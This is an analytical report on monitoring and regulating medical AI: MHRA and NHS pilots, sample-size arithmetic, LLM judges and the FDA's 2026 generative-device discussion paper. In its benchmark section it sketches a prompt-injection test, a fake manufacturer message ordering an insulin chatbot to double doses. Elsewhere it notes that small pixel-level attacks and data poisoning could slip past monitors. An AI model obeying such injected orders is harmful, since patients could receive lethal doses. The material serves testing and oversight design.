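An incident report describes one event that somebody noticed. Bias is a difference in error rates between patient groups, so a single report, such as one of a missed fracture in a Black patient, cannot establish it. Many hallucinations are never reported because the clinician simply corrects the note or doesn't notice the error.

Reports about AI devices in the FDA's database often contain too little detail to show whether the AI was involved. Researchers at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, read 429 of them for a study published in 2024. They judged that 108 (25%) might have involved the AI and that another 148 (34%) did not have enough information to tell.

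Recalls are better evidence that a device was faulty, but they depend on someone finding the fault. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* counted 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, involving 60 products. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. These figures do not show whether the errors mainly affected one group of patients. The 890 devices without recalls may have been sound, or nobody may have checked them closely enough.

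The MHRA has the same difficulty interpreting a lack of reports. By its March 2025 workshop, it had received few about AI devices. Participants offered three explanations: the products work well, people do not know what to report or how, or effective monitoring is too difficult. They also described errors in the National Health Service (NHS) that had not become widely known, which suggests that good performance does not fully explain the low number of reports. Some thought manufacturers might avoid the reporting system because a report could look like an admission of wrongdoing.

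British law now treats any erroneous result from a diagnostic device as a reportable incident. Taken literally, this includes every missed diagnosis, even when the device performs as its manufacturer promised. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses 100 of every 1,000 ill patients it assesses. Some workshop participants feared that so many reports would overwhelm the system. According to the workshop's report, the legal duty applies regardless of volume, but the MHRA can agree special arrangements with manufacturers that have many incidents to report.

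At a later workshop on Eye2Gene, participants agreed that AI tools should have a simple built-in way for clinicians to say whether an output seemed right, perhaps with a link to the Yellow Card scheme. This would make reporting much easier, but it would still capture only the errors that a busy clinician recognised.

### How many outputs someone has to check

The alternative is to review a sample of outputs regularly, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose that 1.5% of a tool's outputs are normally faulty and a hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles to 3%. The number of outputs it has to review is approximately

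n = [(1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The answer is about 650 outputs. Reviewers would expect to find about 10 faulty ones if nothing had changed and about 20 if the rate had doubled.

Now suppose that the rate doubles only for a group that makes up 5% of patients:

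| How the hospital looks for the rise | Outputs to review |
|---|---|
| Reviews outputs from that group only | About 650 |
| Reviews a random sample of all outputs, then separates the group | About 13,000 |
| Watches only the overall rate, which rises from 1.5% to 1.575% | About 209,000 |

At five minutes each, 650 reviews take about 54 hours, while 13,000 take nearly 1,100, or almost seven months of full-time work for one person. Recording which group each patient belongs to therefore saves more than 1,000 hours of reviewing, but it does not shorten the wait for enough notes. A hospital that produces 200 notes a day gets only ten from the group, so it would need 65 days to collect 650.

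These figures apply only if the hospital already knows the normal rate. If it has to measure that rate too, it needs about 1,530 outputs from before the change and the same number from after it. It would need even more if reviewers missed some errors or disagreed about others.

A hospital that runs this test on a fresh sample every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter test would reduce that risk but would take longer to detect a real problem.

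Someone also has to decide how large a change should require action. One suggestion at the March 2025 workshop was that a manufacturer should investigate a deviation of 5%, which could be relative or in percentage points. For a tool with a 1.5% error rate, a relative rise of 5% would bring the rate to 1.575%, which is the tiny change shown in the last row of the table. A rise of five percentage points would bring it to 6.5%, more than four times the normal rate. Participants also suggested a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, which seems more practical as long as both have a stated unit.

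Choosing a threshold for one group of patients is harder still. DeepX Health, which makes AI for assessing skin lesions, asked participants in another MHRA workshop whether a fall in accuracy for a subgroup could trigger an update agreed with the regulator in advance. The participants did not settle on a standard approach. They also recognised that it might not be possible to collect enough British data on some minorities in a reasonable time, and they were wary of retraining the tool on synthetic data instead. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a manufacturer could therefore detect a problem that it lacks the data to fix.

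### Newton's Tree: a dashboard for chest X-ray tools

Two projects in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox, tried out continuous monitoring. In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree tested a dashboard called FAMOS at NHS hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, with chest X-ray software from Qure.ai and Annalise. The dashboard does not measure accuracy, which would require knowing the right diagnosis. It tracks three things that are available immediately:

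- **Input quality:** whether the images differ from those the tool usually receives.
- **AI outputs:** whether the tool's results are changing over time, for example because it reports disease more often.
- **Agreement:** how often clinicians agree with the tool. A very high or rising rate may mean that they are accepting its answers without thinking, which is called automation bias.

Data reached the dashboard with little delay. The dashboard picked out images that showed jewellery or patients in unusual positions, and Glasgow's images had twice as many of these artefacts as those from Leeds. Glasgow's data also fell into four clusters, probably because it came from four hospitals. This is useful to a manufacturer because a tool may perform differently at each hospital.

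Clinicians' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds, although the two sites had a similar mix of cases. Three of the four readers in Leeds were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, the fourth was a trainee, and all worked during the day. The four readers in Glasgow were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning.

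The summary of the MHRA pilot report says the project "identified a pattern of over-reliance", but the detailed results support only a weaker claim. The trainees' agreement with the tool would also rise if they had correctly learned that it was usually right. To distinguish this from over-reliance, the researchers would have needed cases in which they knew the AI was wrong. Each site had only four readers, so one person could have caused much of the difference. The comparison also cannot separate inexperience from tiredness.

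These findings were interim, with 180 X-ray reports reviewed. The project did not find a way to set thresholds for any of the three measures. The dashboard also lacked demographic data, so it could not compare groups of patients. It would probably not detect an attack that changed each pixel by 1/255, because the changed image looks normal and the altered result is one among thousands.

### NHS England: a change that the monitor missed

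The second project had more control over its data because all of it was synthetic. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, is developing a tool called Safe Summarisation that turns the notes from a hospital stay into a structured summary. A language model first copies relevant quotations from the notes, and software checks that each one appears there. The model then writes the summary from the quotations, and a clinician can accept it, edit it or start again.

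Another language model scores each summary for qualities such as groundedness (whether the notes support it), completeness, conciseness and readability. To detect a change, the team compared the scores from before and after with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of summaries that score x or less before and after the change. If 30% of the old summaries scored 0.8 or less and 50% of the new ones did, D is at least 0.2. The test can detect a change in the spread of scores even when the average stays the same.

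The team first replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summaries became more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because the new model included more information. The monitoring worked as intended, but the new model failed the team's preset criterion that no measure should get significantly worse. In another test, telling the model to write as a senior consultant made its summaries more complete, and telling it to write as an administrative assistant made them more readable. Small changes to a tool's instructions can therefore alter its output enough to need testing.

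Next, the team added a disease unknown to the model to the second half of four weeks of notes, but the scores did not change. NHS England gives two explanations, with very different consequences for safety. The summarising model may have inferred enough from the surrounding text to write a good summary, in which case there was nothing to detect. Or the judging model, for which the disease was also new, may have missed errors in the summaries. Doctors could have found out which explanation was right by reading a sample of the summaries.

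The monitor detected the disease only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes, leaving little more than the disease's name. Completeness then fell, and it recovered when the team gave the model information about the disease. NHS England acknowledges that the test was artificial, since the fall came from giving the model less to summarise. The organisation concluded that watching for unfamiliar terms in incoming notes and getting quick feedback from clinicians would work better than relying on a second model.

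The scores were also unreliable. When the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, groundedness was always a perfect 1.0, while completeness varied widely. The more a score varies by chance, the more summaries a hospital needs to detect a real change. The perfect groundedness score could mean that the safeguards were working, as NHS England believes, or that the judging model could not recognise unsupported statements. It is hard to tell which, because nobody had calibrated the judging model against doctors.

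NHS England therefore developed another check for completeness. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers each one twice, first from the original notes and then from the summary, and software compares the meaning of the two answers. If the notes contain the answer and the summary does not, the score is zero. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, but it is less suited to hallucinations, because an invented statement on a subject outside the 49 questions would not affect the score.

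The project did not resolve how to test for bias or how to weight errors by severity, and its test scenarios did not include an attack. It also raised the problem of cumulative change. If a manufacturer compares each update only with the previous version, ten updates that each lose a little accuracy could all pass. Comparing every update with the originally approved version would avoid this.

### Clinicians may check less as they come to trust a tool

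Because clinicians may check a reliable tool less carefully, as participants in the Airlock's second phase suspected, the MHRA concluded that human oversight should not count as a fixed safeguard. The number of errors that reach a patient's record depends on both the tool and the person:

errors that reach the record = the tool's error rate × the share that clinicians miss

Errors in patients' records can increase even when a tool becomes more accurate, if clinicians miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose 3% of a tool's statements are wrong and clinicians miss a fifth of the errors, leaving 0.6% of statements wrong in the final record. If an update halves the tool's error rate to 1.5% but clinicians now miss half of the errors, the figure rises to 0.75%.

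There is little direct evidence for this decline. The conclusion rests mostly on participants' opinions, and the rising agreement in Glasgow is only suggestive. NHS England had planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the test because it lacked time and an established group of users. A related project measured "edit depth", or how much clinicians changed each summary before accepting it. Edit depth rose after a model change that users disliked, so it can help to identify a bad update.

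A fall in edit depth is harder to interpret, because clinicians make fewer changes both when they stop reading carefully and when the summaries improve. Shorter review times are ambiguous for the same reason. A more direct test would be to put known errors into a few drafts, with a safeguard to keep them out of patients' records, and count how many the clinicians correct. Repeating this every few months would show whether their checks were getting worse.

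Some manufacturers want to reduce human checks. DeepX Health proposed removing clinicians' confirmation of its results in stages, under a plan approved in advance. Participants could not say whether regulators should allow this without a full new assessment. Human review is imperfect, and clinicians in the Airlock acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes. But a hospital that removes the check loses evidence of the tool's errors, because clinicians' corrections are often the only record of them.

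### The FDA asks who should do the monitoring

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources people used, how they detected drift, what prompted them to act, and how clinicians' use of a device affected its results. The request was not guidance and did not require anyone to monitor devices. The answers matter more now because the FDA suggested in August 2026 it might accept more uncertainty before approving some devices.

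In its reply, the American Hospital Association supported monitoring in proportion to risk, but warned that many hospitals, especially small and rural ones, lack the staff and money to evaluate AI tools continuously. It wanted manufacturers to do more of the work, since hospitals often cannot see how a product reaches its results.

The sample sizes above support the hospitals' case. A small hospital that uses a tool 20 times a day would take 650 days to produce 13,000 outputs, and by then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the model. A manufacturer can reach the same number in days by combining data from all its customers. But combined data can hide a fault at one site, such as errors on images from a new scanner, and the hospital holds the records of patients' outcomes. Each needs information from the other, but participants in the MHRA's March 2025 workshop reported that hospitals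 and manufacturers had little contact once a product was in use.

### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise the government on new rules. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses, according to the health-technology news site HTN (*National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on monitoring after release. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the percentages do not represent clinicians or the public in general.

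The Commission published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026 in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises them. They include more regular reports on how AI devices perform, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and fines for companies that break the rules. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* reports that the Commission also wants the public to have access to safety information.

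Another recommendation would allow some products to enter use in stages. A manufacturer would first deploy its product, with extra safeguards, in hospitals that have shown they are ready to manage AI, and collect the evidence for full authorisation there. This would produce better data than waiting for incident reports. But these hospitals may not have typical patients or staff, so a tool that does well in them could do worse elsewhere.

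The Commission would divide responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators, and have contracts state which risks each side controls. That could prevent a hospital from assuming that the manufacturer is checking for hallucinations while the manufacturer relies on the hospital's doctors to do it. Regular performance reports will help detect the three failures only if they include measures besides average accuracy.

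The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA opened applications the same day for a third phase of the AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

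Better monitoring of medical devices may still leave out many of the scribes, the tools that write clinical notes. The MHRA confirms in recent guidance that some scribes are not medical devices under the current rules, if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify which software it covers. Until that happens, the MHRA advises users of these scribes to consider what information and practices they need to use them safely.

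## August 2026: the FDA's proposal to examine generative devices as clinicians are examined

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper, not guidance. It changes no policy and leaves open whether current law would allow everything it describes. Its main idea is to test a generative device roughly the way doctors are tested, with an exam, then practice under observation, then regular checks once the device is in use. The FDA asked 26 questions about this approach and took comments until 19 October.

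Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA moved slowly on AI devices in general after a first discussion paper in 2019. But the agency began approving manufacturers' plans for future software changes in 2020, before issuing its own guidance and several years before Congress formally authorised such plans. The first generative devices could likewise set a standard before there is formal policy.

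### Why a sample of cases may not be enough

Manufacturers test a predictive tool on a sample of cases and assume it will perform about as well on similar ones. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA thinks sampling inputs and outputs may be impractical for generative devices. According to the FDA's paper, as quoted by the health-technology site Digital Health Insights, methods designed for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs "may not be appropriate" for these devices.

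If a chatbot's advice depends on ten facts about the patient, each with five possible values, there are nearly 10 million combinations, before counting the different ways to phrase them. A few thousand real conversations, chosen at random, would still give a good estimate of the chatbot's average error rate, just as an opinion poll can survey a small sample of a large population. But there are no real conversations to choose from before release, and even a good sample would probably miss rare, dangerous errors.

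The FDA reasons by comparison with doctors, who aren't tested on every case they might meet. Examiners test a range of skills and infer the rest. That inference is weaker for a language model, because its abilities can be very uneven. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a near-perfect average score in the tests by Feier and colleagues but failed at least one scenario completely. A weakness in a device also affects everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

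The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to broad claims of "competency" because they imply a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Most of the tests the FDA describes already do this, so the disagreement is partly about the word "competency".

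### A grid of independence and harm

The FDA would start by placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, describes four levels of independence:

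- information that recommends no particular action, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that points to an action, such as going to an emergency department
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would be high-risk, even though the device is only giving information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would be lower-risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

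A chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin once a day might ask for their morning blood-sugar readings and tell them whether to change the dose. Too much insulin can cause a coma or death, and the FDA's examples place insulin adjustment high on the grid. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move the chatbot down, because the FDA would judge the substance of the advice. It could move up because patients use it directly and usually cannot check a dose themselves.

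The manufacturer also could not classify the chatbot by its first few messages. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is concerned about conversations that start with general information and shift towards instructions. The risk would be lower if a nurse approved every dose change before the patient saw it, provided the nurse actually checked each one. If the chatbot controlled an insulin pump, it would move to the autonomous end of the scale.

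Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the risk-management standard ISO 14971, because less supervision makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm and the other axis covers how severe that harm would be. But neither axis measures how often the device is wrong. The tests are supposed to establish that, after the grid determines how much testing the device needs.

It currently cannot do so, because the FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires. Covington adds that the paper does not explain how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, or which functions count as devices at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, two manufacturers could place the same insulin chatbot differently on the grid. The Chamber also fears that sharp category lines would lead companies to design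 around them instead of reducing the risk.

The Chamber argues that the FDA should consider whether someone qualified checks a tool's output before anyone acts on it, rather than presume the tool is riskier because patients use it. The insulin chatbot would be considered riskier under either approach, because patients use it and no one qualified checks its output before they act on it.

### The ten benchmark elements

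The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, consists of standard tests that involve no patients. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the manufacturer would test the finished product, not only the foundation model, because prompts, retrieval and guardrails all affect the result. For example, a cautionary prompt made GPT-5 far less likely to accept invented medical details.

The paper lists ten elements, and the manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The descriptions below follow the Innolitics account, and the last column gives the failure each element could help reveal.

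| Element | What the tests look for | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Missed emergencies, false reassurance, needless referrals | None directly |
| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drifting out of scope, refusing too much | Attacks |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Hallucination |
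| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Mistakes about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients | Hallucination |
| Information gathering and analysis | Missing follow-up questions, settling on an explanation too soon | Omission, in part |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Wrong doses, wrong unit conversions, implausible values | Hallucination, in part |
| Communication and comprehension | Text that patients cannot follow, coercive language, encouragement of blind trust | Bias, in part |
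| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Answers that change with repetition, rewording or the order of the facts | Hallucination and attacks, in part |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy | Bias |
| Agentic competencies | Unsafe plans, unnoticed errors in other software, irreversible actions without a human check | Attacks, in part |

The last element applies only to devices that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. It would apply to the insulin chatbot if the chatbot could send prescriptions to a pharmacy.

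Blood-sugar units would make a good test of the chatbot's arithmetic. American meters usually show milligrams per decilitre, while many other countries use millimoles per litre, and one millimole per litre equals 18 milligrams per decilitre. If a patient with a foreign meter types "7", the reading is 126 in American units. A chatbot that assumes American units should recognise that 7 is implausible and ask which units the meter uses. To test escalation, the manufacturer could script a patient who is shaking and confused, both possible signs of dangerously low blood sugar. To test scope, it could paste in a message, purportedly from the manufacturer, ordering the chatbot to double every dose.

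### What the ten elements leave uncovered

Hallucination has no element of its own, although RAPS reports that the paper lists it among the risks. The relevant tests are spread over several elements, so a manufacturer could apparently complete them all without reporting a hallucination rate, which the FDA's advisers had asked for in 2024.

The clinical knowledge tests should catch false medical facts, but they may not catch text that misrepresents what the patient said. Suppose a patient reports injecting 20 units of insulin and the chatbot later treats the dose as 30. Advice to cut the dose to 28 units might be sound for someone on 30, but it would raise this patient's dose by 40%. "Task fidelity" could be read to cover such errors. Comparing each claim with the conversation would find them, but no element clearly requires that comparison.

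The attack tests cover manipulation through text but do not appear to cover altered images or poisoned training data, which could affect a generative tool that reads scans. A benchmark is also a fixed set of tests, so a manufacturer can learn to block its prompts without blocking new ones that an attacker writes. Measuring resistance to a determined attacker would require testers who adapt their attacks to the device.

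The element on subgroups is broader than most earlier rules on bias because it includes dialect, accent and literacy. However, the accounts of the paper mention no maximum gap between groups and no required measure. Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the paper does not mention neurodivergent users. An autistic patient might describe symptoms in ways that a test script does not cover. Researchers found that Whisper produced more invented text for people with aphasia only because they had chosen to test that group.

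Lenz's more basic criticism is that the paper does not explain how manufacturers, who are supposed to set pass marks in advance, should derive them for a device whose outputs vary. She suggests that the FDA should have dealt with this before it discussed risk and methods of assessment.

### Five ways to confirm the results in practice

A chatbot that passes an exam may still fail with real patients, so the FDA suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, and lists five methods in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the insulin chatbot, they might work as follows:

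| Method | How it might work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The chatbot processes the readings and messages of past patients | The patients cannot answer its questions |
| Shadow deployment | It runs alongside a real clinic, but its advice stays hidden | Nobody acts on the advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients, including one whose blood sugar is falling | Actors know what to mention |
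| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its advice on real cases, sometimes without knowing the source | They judge the advice, not its results |
| Prospective study | Patients use it under observation, perhaps in a randomised trial | It is slow and costly, and errors could hurt participants |

Not every device would need a prospective study. The paper does not specify which method the insulin chatbot would need, but the chatbot's place on the grid suggests it would need a prospective study after the cheaper methods. Only that study could show whether patients who follow the advice have dangerously low blood sugar more often.

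The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for examples of when shadow deployment would be reliable enough to support approval. Shadow deployment appeals to manufacturers because it uses real cases at no risk to patients. But it works much better for a tool that reads existing records than for a chatbot, whose questions would change what the patient says next.

### Comparing a device with a panel or a median clinician

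Two good doctors may recommend different insulin doses, so testers can't rely on a single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician, one in the middle of the range in ordinary practice.

The choice of comparator can decide whether the chatbot passes. Suppose that 3% of its recommendations are unsafe, compared with 4% for the median clinician and 1% for a panel that discusses each case. The chatbot would pass if compared with the clinician but fail if compared with the panel. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks about comparing the device with the care that patients would get without it. If patients would otherwise wait three months for anyone to adjust their insulin, even a chatbot slightly worse than the median clinician might benefit them.

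A chatbot could also match the median clinician overall and still have failures that the average hides. It might do better than clinicians for most patients but worse for those who write in a second language, or it might make fewer but more dangerous errors.

Sample size is a problem too, and the FDA asked for advice on it. If the chatbot and the median clinician both gave unsafe advice 4% of the time, the manufacturer would need someone to judge about 12,000 recommendations, 6,000 from each, to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot was at most one percentage point worse.

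### When a language model may act as the judge

Having clinicians judge thousands of answers is expensive, so the FDA would allow a language model to judge them on certain conditions. The agency would expect any judge, human or model, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the device's underlying model. Innolitics adds that a model judge should be qualified in the relevant field and checked against a sample that people have judged. The consultancy has promoted such judges since 2024 and charges to build them, but the MHRA's experience with Philips also suggests that checking them against people is necessary.

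Having different companies own the models would not solve the problem that the FDA scientist Aldo Badano raised in 2024, because the models may still have been trained on the same text.

Rare errors create a further difficulty. Suppose that 2% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, and that the judge catches 95% of the unsafe ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 190 unsafe answers and 490 safe ones, for a measured rate of 6.8%. The manufacturer can correct this figure if it knows the judge's error rates:

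true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.8% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 2%. But if the manufacturer estimated the false-alarm rate from 1,000 answers judged by clinicians, that estimate could easily be off by 1.4 points, so the true rate of unsafe answers could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.5%. The clinicians' 1,000 judgements alone would give a narrower range, from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The judge is more useful as a filter, because clinicians who check the 680 answers it flags will find 190 of the 200 unsafe ones without reading all 10,000. They would still need to read some unflagged answers to estimate how many unsafe ones the judge missed.

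### Confidential files on foundation models

The insulin chatbot's maker probably did not build the underlying model and may know little about how it was trained. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file, which device manufacturers could refer to in their applications. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to an arrangement for drugs, in which a company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA what they contain without telling the drug companies that use them.

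The file could cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results by patient group, its guardrails and a commitment to announce updates. It could therefore help with bias, hallucination and adversarial vulnerability, and it is the part of the proposal most relevant to data poisoning. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device's manufacturer would still have to show that the product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

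The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to take part, and asks what would make the files useful. General-purpose model companies earn most of their money elsewhere, and disclosing failures could expose them to legal risk. Innolitics thinks developers might use the files to attract health companies as customers.

The more immediate danger is that an overnight update by the model's developer may change the insulin chatbot's advice, although its manufacturer has changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes. Contracts can require notice or let the manufacturer stay on a fixed version. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could also rerun a standard test every night, which would catch unannounced changes if the test covered the behaviour that changed.

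### Can monitoring replace evidence before approval?

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies. The FDA paper's most consequential proposal is that the agency might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards, for example by repeating the benchmarks or having clinicians review samples. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this trade a notable theme of the paper.

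Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours shifting from premarket studies towards monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring costs less up front and can find problems that nobody predicted. The argument is convincing for a model that changes every few months, but Innolitics's clients would save money from the change.

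The American Medical Association (AMA) responded to the FDA by calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. It gave its reasoning in an earlier dispute about Utah's trial of autonomous prescribing. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, quotes the association's Dr. Whyte as writing that doctors must be able to trust that AI has been rigorously evaluated before it enters care.

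Hospitals could gain from the trade if manufacturers did the monitoring. In its reply to the FDA's 2025 request, the American Hospital Association warned of the burden on small hospitals and suggested that detailed monitoring plans from manufacturers could speed up clearance, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

To see what the trade could mean for patients, suppose the insulin chatbot has 10,000 users who each get one dose recommendation a week. If the manufacturer had checked 300 recommendations before approval and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 dangerous recommendations a week. If it had checked 3,000 and found none, the rate could still be about 0.1%, or ten a week. Clinicians who reviewed a random 200 recommendations each week after release would have an 87% chance of seeing a dangerous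 one in the first week if the rate were 1%, but only an 18% chance if it were 0.1%.

Monitoring would therefore probably reveal a bad chatbot quickly, but only after dozens of people had received dangerous advice. That may be acceptable for a tool that suggests creams for rashes, but it is much harder to justify for one that advises on insulin. Relying on monitoring to catch bias is even harder to justify, because bias can take months to show up in patients' outcomes.

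Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade in practice. Its guidance on other devices already allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Groups representing health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A family doctor whose patient uses the insulin chatbot has not seen the prompts or the test results, and may not see the conversation.

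*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that in late October the AMA published its own framework for dividing responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. Doctors have an interest in limiting their liability, but it is also true that only the manufacturer can fix a fault for every user at once.

Digital Health Insights points out that comparing a chatbot with the median clinician leaves liability unresolved. When a doctor gives a dangerous dose, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have done the same. A chatbot as good as the median clinician will still harm some patients, and its overall score would not show whether a particular error was excusable.

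### Exam questions in the training data

Public benchmarks let anyone compare products, but their questions can leak into a model's training text, so that the model recalls answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can answer 80% of unfamiliar questions, and 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked. If it gets all the leaked ones right, it scores 86%. The FDA acknowledges this problem, known as contamination, in its paper. It also mentions saturation, when most models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and a lack of representative cases.

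The FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep secret test sets and run part of the assessment. This would be a good defence against leaks and would let reviewers compare products on the same questions. However, a manufacturer that failed would have trouble finding out why or disputing a bad question. The tests would also need regular replacement, because each use can expose the questions to another company's systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards. That would bring in expertise, but companies that help develop the standards should not have access to the secret test questions.

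### Whether the FDA has the authority

Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before approval fit the FDA's existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may need new legal powers. This is a serious obstacle to offering easier approval in exchange for monitoring, because a company might not be obliged to keep up the monitoring it had promised. The special controls available under De Novo might partly solve this problem.

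Industry and doctors disagreed about the FDA's powers before the paper came out. In January 2025, Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed considered the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market. The Consumer Technology Association had taken a middle position in an earlier letter, wanting the FDA to look first to existing oversight but conceding that rules built for physical devices would need meaningful adaptation.

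The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts the grid as a guide to evidence but argues that it cannot determine a device's legal class or route to market, which depend on the statute. If the Chamber is right, the insulin chatbot could rank near the top of the grid and still go through 510(k), provided its maker found a suitable predicate.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

One such clearance may already exist. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281), and describes the product as a narrow function built on a language model and supervised by clinicians.

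Other accounts seem to contradict this. The Congressional Research Service found no generative device among those authorised by June 2026, and in September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A cleared product is not necessarily on sale, which could explain MedTech Dive's report but not the Congressional Research Service's finding.

The disagreement is probably about what counts as a generative device. According to the consultancy's analysis, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol inside the product determines what happens. If that is right, the clearance is evidence that a language model can be part of an authorised device, but not that the FDA has accepted a device in which the model itself makes clinical decisions. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any such device by December 2026.

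The insulin chatbot's maker could copy that design. If a fixed formula calculated the dose, testers could check the formula exhaustively, and the language model could not invent a dose. The model could still mishear a reading, misunderstand an accent or follow an injected instruction before the formula received its inputs.
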